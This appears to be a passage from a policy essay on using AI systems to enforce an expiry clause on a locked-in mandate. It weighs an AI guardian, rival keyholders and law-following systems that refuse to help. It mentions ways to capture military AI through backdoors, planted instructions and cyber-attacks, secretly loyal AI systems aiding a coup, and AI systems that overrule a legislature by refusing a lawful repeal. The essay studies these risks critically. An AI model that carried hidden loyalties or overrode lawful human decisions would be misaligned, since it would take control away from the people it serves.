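With AI enforcement, the sequence could end with a machine that nobody can overrule. Forethought's lock-in paper raises the possibility that almost nobody would build an extremely stable institution around a goal they could not later change. People who objected to locking in the border rule on those grounds would have reason to object to locking in the clause too. But a mistaken border rule would do more harm, because it keeps everybody shut in, while a mistaken clause makes each generation vote more often than it would like. A very durable clause is therefore easier to defend than a very durable mandate, provided that the clause applies to rules that can safely lapse.

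### A guardian, rival keyholders, or systems that refuse

Drafters could assign a guardian to enforce the clause. This would be an AI system, separate from the regime, with the sole task of ending the mandate on time. MacAskill's constitutional AGI would prevent anyone from building police or military systems disloyal to the constitution, and a guardian would protect the expiry date in the same way. Its goal could also include an end point, since an AI-run institution can pursue a goal until it meets a stopping condition written into that goal. The guardian could shut down the border machines, wait for the assembly to meet and then switch itself off.

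A guardian that enforces the expiry clause would have to be stronger than the regime, or able to cut off something the regime needed, such as its chips. Whoever captured the guardian would then control the country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways to take over AI systems that command a military, including political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions planted by insiders and cyber-attacks. A successful cyber-attack on such systems lets the attacker use the army as well as disable it. Even if nobody captured the guardian, it could misread the clause and end a mandate that voters had renewed, and nobody would be strong enough to correct it.

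Dividing control of the clause among several rival keyholders would avoid reliance on one system. Suppose five neighbouring governments must all agree before anyone can remove the clause, and the regime has a 20 percent chance of winning over each of them in any 20-year term. If the five decisions are independent and each term starts afresh, the regime has about a 0.03 percent chance of winning over all five in a given term, and the clause has a 98 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

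This result depends heavily on the five governments deciding independently. If there is also a 2 percent chance in each term that a single event leads all five to accept removal at once, the clause's chance of lasting 1,000 years falls to 36 percent. Shared AI suppliers could cause such an event, because five governments that took advice from the same model might all accept the same bad argument for removal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for 88 percent of companies' use of large language models through programming interfaces, and warns that a failure at these firms could affect many organisations together. The neighbours could also stop being rivals, or all come to profit from the closed border.

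The third protection is to build the regime's own AI systems so that they refuse to help remove the limit. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose something close to this in *Law-Following AI*. They want AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law even when their users order otherwise, and they suggest requiring governments to show that an agent does so before deploying it. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so benefits their user and they expect to get away with it.

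The proposal allows some legal risk and does not cover every law, so drafters would have to place the expiry clause among the laws that an agent must always obey. A harder problem is that removing the clause may be legal. Officials drafted the German law of 1934 and El Salvador's amendments in the proper form, so a system that followed the law would have helped them. A system that refused to help with a lawful repeal would overrule the legislature, as a guardian could.

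Refusal can also be too passive. Davidson argues that a coup could succeed with 10 percent of an army's AI systems secretly loyal to the plotters if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Similarly, a few loyal machines could keep the border gates shut after expiry while the rest stood idle. Drafters could require every system to publicly report any order to ignore the expiry date. That would raise q without giving the systems power over the regime, but it would help only while enough of the people who heard the report could still refuse.
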